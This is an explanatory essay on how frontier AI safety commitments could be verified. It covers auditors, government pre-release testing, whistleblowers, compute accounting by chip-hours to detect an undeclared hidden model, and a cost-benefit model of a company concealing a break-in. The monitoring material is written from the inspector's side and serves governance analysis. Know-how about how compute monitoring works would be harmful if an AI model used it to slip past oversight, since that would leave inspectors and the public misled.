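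Moderate audits of all six companies in the White House accord would cost around $6 million at the lower estimate, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Qualified auditors may be scarcer. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

Auditors may also lack independence, since the companies they audit usually pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators might befriend the people they are meant to criticise. The American inspectors who lived beside the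 Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk faced less risk of this because they worked for a rival government. Chiodo also objected that Anthropic would keep the right to remove sensitive or proprietary material, although Amodei ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable.

The White House accord is vaguer. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may conduct these audits or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but her examples are sensible. An auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or might accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. A badly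 designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

Government testers do not depend on the developer for their pay. An American executive order of June 2026 asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, a letter from advocates, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. A month of testing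 before release would begin two months into Heron's internal use, around the time of the break-in.

Whistleblowers could reveal any deliberate breach, including a hidden model, without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls whistleblowers and interviews critical if governments need verification soon. The IAEA's discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). Whistleblowing works only if someone who knows about a problem is willing to talk, so it cannot reveal flaws that no one has noticed. Rewards might encourage people to come forward, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that other governments may see them as payments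 for disloyalty.

### Counting the work that chips do

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, which gives inspectors something physical to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical methods. Chips could keep secure records of what they run. Separate devices could examine the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure electricity use, and inspectors could compare it with the work the company has declared.

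Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days:

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours.

The developer declares 12 million chip-hours for training Heron, 7 million for serving customers and 1 million of idle time. That leaves 1.6 million unexplained, enough to run 1,000 chips for 67 days. An inspector who found this gap would have good reason to ask about a second model. Even if the numbers added up, the inspector would not know whether Heron was safe. Similarly, gamma rays could reveal that a reactor was running but not the condition of its booster.

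Monitoring could also confirm that a company had tested the model it claimed to have tested. But as Baker and colleagues stress, someone still has to work out whether passing the test makes a model safe. They think states could eventually combine the technical methods with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, so that the whole system would not fail if one of them did. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and the technical methods will remain unreliable until researchers solve several hard problems.

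Companies and governments also have reasons to resist monitoring, which could expose secrets, slow innovation and give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues would limit it to very large computing projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Inspectors could then enter without seeing military work, a separation that was impossible on a Soviet radar satellite.

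### When hiding a problem pays

After the break-in, Heron's developer can report it or keep quiet. Let G be what the company gains by hiding it, including the delay and bad publicity it avoids. Let p be the chance that someone finds out, and L what the company then loses. Hiding does not pay if

p × L > G.

Suppose G is $100 million and p is 10 per cent without inspections. The loss starts at $1 million, California's maximum fine. Inspections raise p to 60 per cent, liability adds $300 million to the loss, and damage to the company's reputation adds $200 million. All these numbers except the fine are invented.

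| Pressure on the company | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | Yes |
| Fine and inspection | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Fine and reputation | 10% | $201 million | $20.1 million | Yes |
| Fine and liability | 10% | $301 million | $30.1 million | Yes |
| Fine, reputation and liability | 10% | $501 million | $50.1 million | Yes |
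| Fine, inspection and reputation | 60% | $201 million | $120.6 million | No |
| Fine, inspection and liability | 60% | $301 million | $180.6 million | No |

With a fine of $1 million, even certain detection would not change the company's decision. Without inspections, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion to change it. Inspection deters the company here only if getting caught also brings a serious loss. If the company risks both liability and damage to its reputation, a detection rate of just over 20 per cent is enough.

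Cosmos 954 resembles the case where detection is likely but the penalty is low. Its debris was bound to attract attention, but the Soviet Union eventually paid only C$3 million, which was probably small compared with the military value of its radar satellites.

AI harm is hard to trace, which weakens liability. If victims could prove their case only half the time, liability would add $150 million on average instead of $300 million. With inspection but no damage to reputation, the expected loss would then be 0.6 × $151 million = $90.6 million, and hiding would be profitable again. Good records of what a model did could therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty.

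The example covers only a company that deliberately conceals a break-in, not one that hasn't noticed it. Liability for all harm gives a company a reason to look harder for break-ins, but a penalty that applies only to known problems may encourage it not to look. Auditors who run their own tests could find what the company missed.

### When voluntary rules work

Voluntary rules have no fines or inspectors of their own, so they depend heavily on the peer pressure that Chernykh describes. That pressure works only if others can recognise a breach. A missed deadline, such as the one set in Seoul, therefore embarrasses a company more easily than a poor risk estimate.

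The White House accord had four commitments but no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Journalists can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that never completes an audit could still say that one was under way.

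Publishing a safety framework was a voluntary promise in Seoul in 2024 and became a legal duty for large developers in California in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Californian law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims, but says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. A draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), includes a part on independent verification and whistleblower protection. This sequence fits Chernykh's point that national laws can make soft rules binding, but it does not prove that the voluntary promises led to the laws.

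Some researchers would skip the voluntary stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with inspection. But states can leave such treaties, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and a permanent member of the Security Council can shield itself or an ally from punishment. Several scholars in Hatz's review recommend shared norms, greater openness and contact between experts where verification is too difficult. Rival developers could start with the duty to warn, since a victim can often tell whether a warning arrived and the developer need not reveal how its model works.
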